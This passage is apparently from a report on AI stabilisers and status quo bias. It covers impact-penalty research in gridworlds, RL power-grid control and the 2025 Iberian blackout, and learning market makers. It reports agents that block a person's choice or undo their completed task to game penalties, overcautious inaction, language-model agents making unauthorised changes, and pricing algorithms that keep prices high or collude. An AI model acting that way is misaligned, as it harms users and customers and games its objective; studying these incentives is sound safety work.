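where F is the probability that a future task calls for that state and γ is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. With γ at 0.99, the agent blocks the change unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to call for the new state as for the old one. The same comparison holds at the next step, so it postpones the change indefinitely.

An inaction baseline removes this reward for blocking, but it doesn't always penalise blocking. Suppose the owner of the two vases decides to smash one and the agent stops her. The vase is broken in the baseline, but the simple version of relative reachability gives a penalty of zero because the agent could still break it. An agent with a separate instruction to reduce volatility would therefore receive no penalty for blocking her. Counting gains in reachability as well as losses would raise the penalty to 0.5, but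 Krakovna and colleagues warn that this also makes it harder for the agent to bring about desirable change.

### Undoing a completed task

The inaction baseline has a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in the Vase gridworld. A belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behaviour called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalised at every step until it restores the outcome it had prevented.

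A bank's AI could face the same incentive. If it were rewarded for lending to a new firm, then penalised for every later difference from a world without the loan, its best move after receiving the reward might be to call in the loan. Such a system would favour established firms even if it had no rule about them.

The starting-state baseline worked well in Vase, although it left the diner without a meal in the sushi world. In both worlds, a belt carries an object towards an irreversible change at its end. People want the vase saved and the sushi eaten, but a penalty on change doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

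Stepwise inaction passed both tests. It avoids offsetting because the agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes it. But Krakovna and colleagues argued against it in 2020, using the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for that expected breakage when it opens the door. A broken vase then becomes the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues recommended measuring from the start of the episode instead, which brings back the risk of offsetting.

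Another drawback of the stepwise baseline for a stabiliser is that it treats the results of the agent's own earlier actions as normal. A reference that follows a price the agent has already damped has the same weakness.

### When doing nothing is not neutral

Both inaction baselines work best when doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that it often isn't when a system is in continuous control. If an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash, so a penalty for departing from that outcome is a poor guide to safe driving.

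Many stabilisers operate continuously. If an AI has supported a market for years, investors will have made plans that depend on it, and its sudden inaction might cause a crash. Its designers would need a default other than inaction, such as last month's level of support, and would have to justify that level. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

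They also argue that inaction baselines can favour inaction in systems with nonlinear dynamics, particularly chaotic ones, where small causes have large effects. Almost any action in such a system leads to a very different future from doing nothing, so it carries a heavy penalty. The agent does nothing if the penalty weight β is high, but a β low enough to let it act may be too weak to prevent real harm. Lowering β in steps may therefore take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Better prediction makes the problem worse because the agent foresees more differences.

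One suggested remedy is for the agent to compare probabilities instead of single futures. Buying shares might change which prices rise tomorrow without changing the chance of a crash, and an agent that compared probabilities could ignore those price changes. The researchers who suggested this knew of no working version.

An impact penalty can produce omission bias or status quo bias, depending on the baseline. Inaction baselines can keep an agent from acting at all, while the starting-state baseline made the agent in the Sushi environment act to preserve the starting state.

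Impact penalties can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An impact penalty would discourage it from using the discovery, because cleaner air is also a departure from the baseline. Their paper contains only arguments, no experiments, so it shows how these penalties could fail but not how often they do.

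### Inferring what people want from the world as it is

If a penalty discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones, the agent needs evidence about what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) looks for this evidence in the initial state of a robot's surroundings, which people have usually arranged to suit themselves. For example, if Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle and the vase is still intact, she probably cares about it. The paper's algorithm searches for the preferences that best explain how Alice's past actions could have led to the present state. The robot then combines these preferences with its task.

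In one test, a toy train runs along a track while the robot heads for a door. A simple penalty on any difference from the starting state made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. With the inferred preferences, the robot left the train running. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep going. Both the simple penalty and relative reachability counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop unless its task rewarded keeping it running. The inferred preferences reflected that Alice had already used a battery, so the robot supplied another.

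This method can therefore support some kinds of change, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences it infers will usually favour keeping the world as the robot found it. The algorithm also favours arrangements that have lasted longer. The longer it assumes Alice has been active, the more strongly it infers from an unbroken vase that she values the vase. If she has collected only two apples in 100 steps, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples.

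That reasoning would be risky if applied to a society. An AI could mistake an old law for a popular one, or a poor group's slow progress for a lack of ambition. These tests also involve only one person, whereas a country's institutions mostly reflect the wishes of those who had the power to shape them. An AI that used this method could therefore attribute the preferences of incumbents to everyone.

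### From gridworlds to larger agents

Researchers can use a gridworld to show that an incentive exists. The Sushi gridworld is simple enough for them to work out which behaviour earns the most reward, so they can tell that the agent takes the dish because of the reward formula rather than a training failure. A more capable agent maximising the same reward in the same world would also take the dish.

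Gridworlds can't show how often interference matters in practice. Researchers designed the Sushi gridworld to bring out interference, so a score of 0 doesn't show how often a real system would have both the opportunity to block someone's choice and a reward for doing so. Exact relative reachability is also impractical in larger worlds because it requires comparing every pair of states.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, set in a version of Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of living and dead cells evolve by themselves. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the early gridworlds had a handful of preset levels with one immediate side effect each, while SafeLife generates levels at random, with many possible side effects that unfold over time. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found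 that an agent with an attainable-utility penalty could complete its tasks in SafeLife and still avoid many side effects. So the penalty doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acting in chaotic surroundings. The result concerns damage the agent itself causes, and doesn't settle whether the agent would interfere with other people's choices.

Work on language-model agents has largely moved away from baselines. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, write that earlier researchers penalised agents for making states unreachable, while those who study language models have mostly checked finished agents for risky actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change the user had not authorised as a side effect. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs,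 and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. These agents tended to do too much, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards inaction.

Penalties are still useful in training. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalised language-model agents for specific bad actions, such as destructive computer commands. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, adding this penalty to the task reward cut violations from 3.7 per episode to 0.7, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions. But when a penalty for errors was the only training signal for a 30-billion-parameter model learning to prove theorems, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is not to try. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty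 to language-model agents and proved that the agent always takes its default action if the penalty is weighted heavily enough.

A stabiliser penalised only for changes in the world has a different incentive from one penalised for its own errors. Doing nothing avoids errors, but it doesn't stop a price from falling or a diner from eating, so a penalty on changes in the world can encourage the stabiliser to intervene. Neither *RLVP* nor *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests this with a larger agent that could block someone else's irreversible choice.

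Judging an agent by what its user has authorised would solve the problem in the restaurant, where nobody told the agent to touch the dish. It would do less to restrain a market stabiliser, because the operators have authorised it to buy and sell shares. A purchase that holds back a warranted price change would pass the check.

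## Power grids: simulated control agents and the aftermath of the 2025 Iberian blackout

An AI that ran a power grid would need more than one target. One is to keep the alternating current at a frequency of 50 cycles a second. If people use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, so the controller has to add power or cut demand. The figure of 50 is an engineering convention, and no producer earns more because it is 50 rather than 51.

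The grid's layout and its generation mix (the share of power that comes from each kind of plant) are less neutral references because both affect who can sell electricity. If the layout sends too much power down one line, the operator may have to order a wind farm behind that line to produce less, even though another layout would have let the farm run at full output. A controller that took last year's generation mix as normal would treat the growth of solar power as a disturbance.

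A neutral target can also favour incumbents if only some plants can help hold it. Spain faced this problem after the blackout of April 2025, when its grid operator relied on gas plants to keep the voltage steady.

### Controlling a grid by switching

Operators usually relieve an overloaded line by paying some plants to produce less and others to produce more. Topology control changes the grid's layout instead. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two ways to do this. An operator can disconnect or reconnect a line, or split a substation, a site where lines, plants and consumers meet. Each substation has several busbars, the conductors to which equipment connects. When all the equipment is on one busbar, power can pass between any of the lines there. Moving some of the equipment to another busbar forces power to take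 different routes.

Switching is cheap because it uses circuit breakers that grids already have. Han, Xu and Hill note in *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) that these breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. But operators make little use of switching, partly because there are far too many possible layouts to search.

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched a series of contests, Learning to Run a Power Network, to see whether reinforcement learning could help operate grids. Each agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. If a line stays above its capacity for three steps in a row, the simulator disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn until the whole grid fails. In some versions an opponent also disconnects lines at unpredictable times.

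In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues added two rules to a well-known agent that had been a strong entry in the 2020 contest. One favoured switching actions that would keep the grid stable even if it lost a line, and the other restored the original layout in calm periods. Together, the rules raised the score of a rule-based version of the agent by 27%.

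A year later, *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) added 500 "target layouts" that the agent could move to before an emergency. At each step, both versions of the agent check the line that is using the largest share of its capacity.

| Load on the busiest line | Older agent | Agent with target layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | Simulates switching actions, starting with those its neural network ranks highest, until one brings the load below 95% | Same |
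| 85% to 95% | Does nothing | Simulates the target layouts and moves to one that brings the load below 85% |
| 80% to 85% | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Below 80% | Returns altered substations to the original layout if this is safe | Same |

The test grid had 118 substations, 186 lines and the generation mix its designers expected for 2050, with fossil fuels supplying less than 3% of the electricity. There were 72,957 possible changes to single substations, and the agents chose from a shortlist of 2,030. Lehna and colleagues ran 52 scenarios of one week each, and repeated them with 20 random seeds.

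An agent that did nothing typically lasted 229 steps (19 hours) before the grid failed. The older agent lasted 988 steps (3.4 days), and the one with target layouts lasted 25% longer, at 1,232 steps (4.3 days). Its average score was also higher, at 41.3 against 37.1, on a scale where 0 matches doing nothing and 80 means completing every scenario. Acting earlier did not explain the gain, since the older agent's score fell to 33.1 when the researchers let it start switching at 85%.

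Of the 50 target layouts that the agent used most, 47 differed from the grid's original layout at only one or two of the 118 substations. Lehna and colleagues conclude that moving too far from the original layout unbalances the grid, at least in this test.

### Whether the original layout deserves its place

That conclusion may be right, but the way they found the target layouts also favoured the original. They ran a rule-based agent through many scenarios and counted how long it stayed in each layout. The agent began every scenario in the original layout and returned to it in calm periods, so it had few chances to find a good layout far away. The simulator may add to this bias because it ends a run if it cannot calculate the power flows, which sometimes happens when the layout is far from the original. Such a failure can mean that the layout would not work, but it can also be purely numerical.

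Layouts that differ more from the original aren't always harmful. The second most used target layout changed four substations, more than any other in the top 50.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested the return rule separately on a small grid with 14 substations. They varied whether an agent had the rule during training and whether it had it in the final test. The table shows how often the agents completed a test episode with no opponent.

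| Rule during training | Rule during the test | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.6% |
| No | Yes, below 95% load | 78.0% |
| Yes, below 90% load | No | 34.0% |
| Yes, below 90% load | Yes, below 95% load | 88.8% |

The rule that restores the original layout helped agents that had trained with it, and they did much worse when it was removed. Adding the rule after training made no difference, so returning to the original layout does not help every agent. A plausible explanation is that agents trained with the rule never learned to manage the layouts their own switching produced, because the rule kept undoing the changes. If so, part of the original layout's value comes from the agents' dependence on it.

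Agents trained against an opponent did not show this dependence. In the same test, those without the rule completed 35.4% of episodes. Those trained with it completed 59.6% when the researchers removed it for the test and 56.8% when they kept it. When the test also included an opponent, no agent completed an episode, and the best use of the rule raised survival only from 5.7% to 6.5% of the steps.

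Other design choices mattered at least as much. Waiting until a line reached 99% of capacity, instead of 95%, raised the completion rate from 78.6% to 92.6%. An agent that combined the best settings completed 94.0% of episodes with the return rule and 91.2% without it. Trained agents used the rule only two to four times in an episode of about 7,000 steps, or 24 days.

These results suggest that the default layout is fairly good and that preferring it is not mere bias. There is also a physical reason to favour it, because in the original layout of the 118-substation grid all the equipment at each substation shares one busbar, which gives power more routes through the grid. A defender of the default can therefore answer Bostrom and Ord's challenge to explain why the present arrangement is better than nearby alternatives.

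A stronger test would follow Samuelson and Zeckhauser by changing only which option is the status quo. Researchers could train an agent with each of several default layouts and compare the results. If the original layout still performed best, its merits would explain the preference. If every default did about equally well, having a familiar layout to return to would matter more than which layout it was. The experiments with the return rule did not include this comparison. They also used grids whose lines and plants stayed the same, whereas a real grid gains new ones, so a default that once suited it can become outdated.

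More recent work shows that an agent can do well without a rule for going back. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes an agent that does nothing until a line becomes dangerously loaded. A neural network then predicts the risk of overload after each possible action, and the agent chooses from those with the lowest predicted risk. On a 14-substation grid, the agent survived all 2,017 steps. A method that simulated every action did too, but took about six times as long per decision. On a 36-substation grid, the agent earned 94.6% of that method's reward and decided about 200 times faster.

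In calm periods this agent keeps whatever layout its last action produced, which resembles omission bias. The agents of Lehna and colleagues act to restore the original layout, which resembles status quo bias. Neither behaviour is a bias if it is the best way to prevent a blackout. Caution about switching is reasonable, because an agent that chose its actions at random on the smallest grid survived for an average of only 1.6 steps.

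Dogoulis and Cordy also point out that the past can constrain an agent less visibly, through the list of actions it can choose from. Many designers cut the huge number of possible actions to a shortlist by simulating past or typical conditions. If conditions change, the best action may not be on the list, in which case the agent cannot choose it however well it has learned.

### Which producers have to cut back

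When switching can't relieve a line, operators turn to curtailment, which means ordering plants to produce less than they could. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts (MW), while an old plant could send 80 MW through it and a new solar farm could send 60. Together they must cut 40 MW, and the line is equally safe whichever plant makes the cut. If both cut back in proportion, the old plant loses about 23 MW and the solar farm about 17. If the solar farm takes the whole cut because it is newer, it loses two thirds of its output.

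The contest's scoring would not distinguish between these outcomes unless they differed in cost. Up to 80 points depend on keeping the grid running, and the rest on energy losses and operating costs. The switching agents described above don't curtail anyone, but a broader agent scored the same way could settle on either division.

There is little evidence on how control agents share out such cuts. Lehna and colleagues mention a team that rewarded its agent for distributing long-term benefits fairly among power plants. This shows that designers can make fairness part of the objective, but not how agents treat newcomers when fairness is left out.

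Van der Sar and colleagues present reinforcement learning as an aid to the people in grid control rooms, who still rely heavily on their own experience. GridOptions, a tool for real grids, suggests layouts a day ahead to relieve congested lines. A human who makes the final decision can reject a poor suggestion, but will never see very different layouts if the tool searches only near the existing one.

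### What caused the Iberian blackout

In the closest real case, the aftermath of the 2025 Iberian blackout, people rather than AI systems decided which power plants should run. They had to judge how much change the grid could safely accept.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years, and the first of its kind because excessive voltage drove it. The panel's 49 members included staff of the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, and of Spain's regulator, but experts from two unaffected operators led it, as ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains.

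Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work.

The panel found no single cause. Renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when they cut their output they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Conventional plants were supposed to help control the voltage, but some did not follow the requirement closely enough, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

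Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants would disconnect to protect themselves. In 20 seconds, Spain lost about 2,000 MW of generation in three steps. The plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect.

A controller can stabilise one quantity while another moves towards its limit. On the day of the blackout, two stabilising measures worked as intended but did not prevent the collapse. Earlier in the day, the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp oscillations in the grid. This stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Later, automatic systems cut off some consumers, a standard defence when generation falls short. This could not stop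 the voltage from rising, and cutting demand can raise it further by leaving lines more lightly loaded.

ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (2026), told its shareholders that the panel had confirmed that Red Eléctrica did not fail. However, ENTSO-E's report expressly avoids assigning responsibility.

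### More gas plants on the schedule

Two days after the blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, began what it calls reinforced operation. In Spain, a daily market determines which plants will run, and the operator then changes the schedule wherever the result would be unsafe. Under reinforced operation, Red Eléctrica used this authority to run more combined-cycle gas plants, which can help control the voltage.

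Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, said in *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* (2025) that it used reinforced operation to limit rapid voltage changes and prevent them from disconnecting small plants on local networks, which it cannot monitor directly. It planned to continue until the authorities had approved and implemented all the new rules, plants complied with their voltage duties, and engineers fully understood the cause of an abnormal oscillation. In 2026 Redeia said that reinforced operation would last until the approved measures were in place and compliance was more certain.

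Running more conventional plants is easy to defend as an emergency measure. Renewable plants were not responding to voltage in April 2025, nobody could change that in two days, and another blackout would have done great harm. But the panel found that voltage support from conventional plants had also been ineffective, so running more of them was not a complete remedy.

The lack of an end date is harder to justify. Engineers may never fully understand an oscillation, and the operator cannot make other companies comply. By contrast, when Spain's regulator, CNMC (2026), changed three operating procedures in January 2026 to steady the voltage, it made the changes temporary and promised to review them within a year. A fixed review date means someone has to make the case again for keeping an emergency measure.

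Reinforced operation also makes it harder to tell when it is no longer needed. As with the damped share price, a steady voltage could mean the grid has become safer, or only that the extra gas plants are still running. Red Eléctrica could find out by running fewer gas plants in one region at a time, in mild conditions and with reserves ready, but each trial would carry some risk of a blackout.

### Costs, gas plants and wasted renewable power

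The cost of changing the schedule was rising well before the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) puts it at €724 million in 2021, €2,057 million in 2024 and €3,347 million in 2025. It attributes the long-term rise to changes in the grid as renewable plants are built, many of them concentrated in certain areas. It says reinforced operation was only a minor part of the cost in 2025. But its earlier estimate for reinforced operation from May to October was €422 million, about a third of the increase from 2024 to 2025, even without November and December.

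Red Eléctrica stresses that the plants set the price, because each receives what it bids. In 2025 they received an average of €165 per megawatt-hour, about 2.5 times the market price. But by the company's own figures, the cost rose that year mainly because it scheduled 47% more energy in this way. The total cost rose by 63%, so the average price rose by only about 11%. These figures cover all the changes it made for safety, so they don't measure how much extra gas Spain burned because of reinforced operation.

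Estimates of the added cost for 2026 vary widely. In early September, El Español's *La 'operación reforzada' de Redeia encarece 3.570 millones la factura* (2026) put it at €3.57 billion. Later that month, El Español's *Las eléctricas rechazan el tope al gas* (2026) put it at just over €1 billion. The two figures may cover different periods or types of cost. El Periódico de la Energía's *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026) reports that power companies and large industrial users put the total cost of operating services at €4.75 billion by mid-November, up 38%. That total includes services that Spain would need anyway. European gas prices also reached their highest level since 2022 that summer, so the bill would probably have risen even if Red Eléctrica had scheduled the same amount of gas power as before.

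The gas plants have come to depend on this work, and now earn more than 80% of their income from the markets that adjust the schedule, according to El Español's *REE exprime a las centrales de gas tras el apagón* (2026). Reinforced operation has therefore helped an older technology keep its place in the grid even though it sells less in the ordinary market. But 10 gigawatts (GW) of the plants' 25 GW capacity were out of action in October 2026, which the newspaper links to the strain of starting and stopping every day.

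It is less clear how much renewable power the policy wasted. Red Eléctrica attributed only 0.8% of the renewable energy that the grid turned away for safety reasons in the first nine months of 2025 to reinforced scheduling. It said that such curtailment had grown mainly because Spain had more renewable plants. It also reports that the grid took 96.6% of the renewable output scheduled in the markets over the whole of 2025. These figures exclude renewable energy that went unsold in the market, for which the company has no estimate. By September 2026, El Español was reporting a sharp rise in curtailment over the summer and €400 million of lost renewable output, but that sum does not separate out the losses caused by the extra gas plants.

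The power companies also say that reinforced operation has no legal basis, while Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that the practice keeps the system secure at the lowest cost. The regulator cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for its work in 2025 by 84%, and Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) lists forecasting errors and the increased use of gas among the reasons.

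Such a payment gives the operator a reason to weigh the cost of caution. But an AI whose only goal was to prevent blackouts would run an extra gas plant if doing so reduced the risk even slightly, no matter how much the plant cost to run or how much solar power it displaced.

### Letting renewable plants control the voltage

Renewable plants can help control voltage if the rules let them and their equipment is ready, but the first changes after the blackout mainly restricted these plants. On 1 October 2025, after more sudden voltage swings, Red Eléctrica issued instructions on how quickly renewable plants could change their output, according to Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2025). The instructions addressed one of the causes the panel later identified, but treated the plants only as a source of disturbance.

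A revised procedure, P.O. 7.4, lets renewable plants control voltage too. Since 17 March 2026, a plant that passes technical tests can receive voltage targets from Red Eléctrica in real time and adjust its reactive power to meet them. It no longer has to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to its output.

Few plants joined at first. By July, plants with 26 GW of capacity were providing the service, including 11 GW from renewables, waste plants and cogeneration (plants that produce both heat and power). Red Eléctrica said only 17% of Spain's generating plants had applied and qualified. It hoped more would join after a June revision of the procedure raised the payment. In July the gazette, BOE (2026), published a regulator's plan to examine whether the incentives were adequate and whether participation should remain voluntary.

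The slow start suggests that there were obstacles besides the operator's caution. Plant owners had to apply and pass tests, and until June the payment may have been too low to make this worthwhile. Unless owners of renewable plants volunteer, the operator has to keep relying on gas plants, even if it would rather not. Equipment on the grid could also reduce this reliance. Red Eléctrica expects planned devices for controlling voltage and oscillations to cut the cost of changing the schedule by about 15%.

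*Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that 15 GW of renewable capacity, out of a possible 32.5 GW, had qualified to help control voltage by the end of October. The regulator had found that qualified capacity rose by 5 GW in three months and that Red Eléctrica was scheduling fewer gas plants to deal with voltage problems. This is some evidence against a fixed preference for the older plants, since the operator used them less as an alternative became available. But the extra scheduling of gas plants had by then lasted 18 months, and more than half of the renewable capacity that could help had still not qualified.

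## Simulated markets with learning market makers

Market makers continuously offer to buy and to sell shares, and they earn the difference between the two prices. Their offers can steady a market by giving people who want to sell quickly a ready buyer. But unlike the operator of a power grid, a market maker works for profit and can change its prices at any time. Researchers have recently used learning algorithms as market makers in simulated markets. Nobody told these algorithms to keep prices steady, but the experiments show how readily they change their prices when conditions change.

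### Adverse selection

A market maker's customers may know more than it does. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so it is worth 2 on average. A market maker that sells it for 2 will lose money on average if some customers have an idea of the true value, because they will buy more often when it is 4. Economists call this adverse selection.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) bases its experiments on this example. Each customer values the share at its true value plus a personal amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. At a price of 2, customers buy 65.5% of the time when the share is worth 4 and 34.5% of the time when it is worth nothing. On average, the shares sold are therefore worth 2.62 and the market maker loses 0.62 on each.

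Raising the price to 2.62 does not quite solve the problem. Fewer customers buy, and those who do are slightly more likely to be getting a share worth 4. The market maker breaks even at 2.68, where

price = E[value | a customer buys at that price].

The right-hand side is the expected value of the share, given that a sale occurs. This is the Glosten–Milgrom price, named after the two economists who published the underlying model in 1985. Competition between two market makers should push the price down to about this level, because either could win every customer by charging slightly less.

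### Learning a price by trial and error

The algorithms start without any of this knowledge. Like the agents in the Sushi gridworld, they use Q-learning, here with an estimate of the profit from each of 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9. After each customer, the algorithm updates its estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × latest profit.

This works like a Kalman filter with a fixed gain of 0.01, except that the estimates for all other prices don't change.

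The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random because it might otherwise never find a better price. The probability of a random pick is e^(−0.00008t) for customer number t, which is 45% after 10,000 customers and less than 2% after 50,000. This decline is sensible as long as the market stays the same, because experimenting costs money, since most random prices are poor, and each trial adds less to what the algorithm has already learned.

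Colliard and colleagues simulated each market setting 1,000 times. In each run, two algorithms served a million customers, and a new share value was drawn for each customer.

### Why the price stays too high

Prices fell over roughly the first 20,000 customers and then settled at an average of 4.97. The competitive price was 2.68, and all 1,000 runs ended above it.

When both algorithms charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per customer. If one charged 4.90 instead, it would earn 0.59, because it would no longer share the customers. The algorithms don't learn this because the feedback is too noisy. At 4.90, about 70% of customers buy nothing, so most trials bring no profit, while the rest bring either 0.90 or 4.90. The standard deviation of the profit is about 1.3, more than four times the gain the algorithm has to detect, and it tries each price at random only about 90 times. The gain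 also shrinks relative to the noise as prices fall, so the algorithms stop experimenting before they reach the competitive level.

Each algorithm also has to learn while its rival's price keeps changing. When the rival's price was fixed at 5, the other algorithm most often ended up charging 4.90, but its average price took about 46,000 customers to reach that level.

Prices came much closer to the competitive level when the algorithms never stopped experimenting. But Colliard and colleagues found no other setting that clearly raised a firm's profit when only that firm adopted it. If a firm's algorithm learns to undercut its rival, the firm gains at first, but then the rival cuts prices too and both earn less. Firms therefore have little reason to fix the problem themselves.

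### Prices that rise with volatility but don't fall with it

After training, Colliard and colleagues changed the asset's volatility (the gap between its two possible values) for 1,000 customers and then changed it back. They widened the gap from 4 to 7 in one experiment and narrowed it to 1 in another. A wider gap worsens adverse selection because the market maker loses more when a customer knows the true value.

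The table shows what each change does to prices and profits if the average value stays at 2. Some financial contracts, unlike shares, can have a negative value. The last row gives the experimental result, and the rows above it follow from the rules of the simulated market.

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4, as in training | Gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 1.5 or 2.5 | 0 or 4 | −1.5 or 5.5 |
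| Competitive price | 2.04 | 2.68 | 4.30 |
| Average profit for each market maker if both charge 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Average profit for one that charges 4.90 instead | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average price the algorithms charged | About 5 | About 5 | Just under 6 |

The algorithms raised their prices within a few hundred customers when volatility rose, but did not lower them when it fell, even though the competitive price had dropped to 2.04.

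For example, suppose an algorithm charges 5 and correctly estimates its profit per customer at 0.30. After some unlucky trials, it estimates the profit from charging 4.90 at 0.25, although the true figure is 0.59. When volatility falls, the algorithm keeps charging 5 and earns 0.40 per customer, so after 100 customers its estimate for that price has risen to about 0.37. The true profit from charging 4.90 has risen by more, to 0.80, but the estimate remains 0.25 because the algorithm no longer tries that price. The gap between the two estimates has grown from 0.05 to 0.12, so it would take a longer run of bad luck at 5 to make the algorithm switch, even though undercutting is now more profitable.

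If volatility rises instead, the profit from charging 5 drops to 0.09. The algorithm's estimate of that profit falls below 0.25 after about 30 customers, and the algorithm switches to the price with the next-highest estimate. If that price is also poor, its estimate soon falls too and the algorithm switches again. At a price of 6, each market maker would earn about 0.18, twice as much as at 5.

Prices drifted back down after the volatile period ended. Colliard and colleagues expect the same asymmetry after other changes that affect profits. Economists have long observed something similar in ordinary shops and call it "rockets and feathers", because prices rise quickly when costs go up but fall slowly when costs go down.

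Samuelson and Zeckhauser's test for status quo bias would compare these algorithms with others that had no old price to keep. In separate runs, algorithms that trained in a calm market from the beginning settled on lower prices, so the experienced algorithms kept a price that new ones would probably not have chosen. The comparison is imperfect because the calm spell lasted for only 1,000 customers, while new algorithms trained on a million. But a longer calm spell might not have lowered the price. In a control experiment with no change in volatility, the average price stayed the same for another million customers, though undercutting would have been profitable throughout.

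The algorithms kept the old price because they had no way to find a better one while it was doing well. They had no general preference for it, and quickly gave it up when it earned less. This costs customers, who go on paying a price that suited a riskier market.

In another experiment, the algorithms showed a related asymmetry in how they responded to information. Two customers arrived in turn before the share's value became known. If the first buys, the share is more likely to be worth 4, so the price for the second should rise; otherwise it should fall. After a purchase, the algorithms raised the average price from 4.8 to 5.8, while the competitive price rises only from 2.8 to 3.4. When the first customer didn't buy, they hardly lowered the price, although the competitive price falls significantly.

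Colliard and colleagues attribute these errors to too little practice in each situation, because the algorithm has to learn separate estimates for each one. They suggest that algorithms may price least competitively in situations that were rare in their training. That would be a serious weakness in a stabiliser, since people would need the stabiliser most in a rare crisis.

### More market makers, lower prices

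As Colliard and colleagues increased the number of market makers from two to ten, the average price moved gradually towards the competitive level. Standard theory predicts that two competitors should be enough to reach that level. But when ten algorithms charge the same price, each gets only a tenth of the sales, so each gains more by undercutting the others. The profit from sharing customers also varies less, which makes that gain easier to detect. The researchers note that a 2019 study of high-frequency traders in Canadian shares found the same gradual pattern.

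This result counts against the idea that learning algorithms lock in the firms already in a market. If they did, extra competitors would make little difference. However, all the algorithms in a run started learning at the same time, so none joined after the others had settled on a price. A newcomer that charged slightly less would take every customer, and the incumbents' profits would drop to zero. Judging by their response to higher volatility, the incumbents would then abandon the old price quickly. They might therefore respond quickly to a challenger even though they are slow to pass on better conditions to customers.

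### Informed traders who hold back

Market makers can set accurate prices only if informed people trade with them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which speculators know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to learn how to trade it. Noise traders trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. A third group buys whenever the price is below its long-run average and sells whenever it is above. The market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell which orders came from which group.

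The speculators profit by buying below the true value, but their own orders push the price towards it. They would earn more if they all traded cautiously, yet each could gain by trading more heavily while the others held back. Dou and colleagues found two ways the algorithms still came to trade cautiously.

One is a price-trigger strategy, in which the speculators trade cautiously as long as the price stays within the range that cautious trading would produce. A larger move suggests that somebody has traded heavily, and they all respond by trading aggressively for a while. This cuts everyone's profits, which deters each of them from trading heavily. The strategy works only if there is little noise trading to hide a deviation and the third group is large enough to keep the speculators' orders from moving the price too much.

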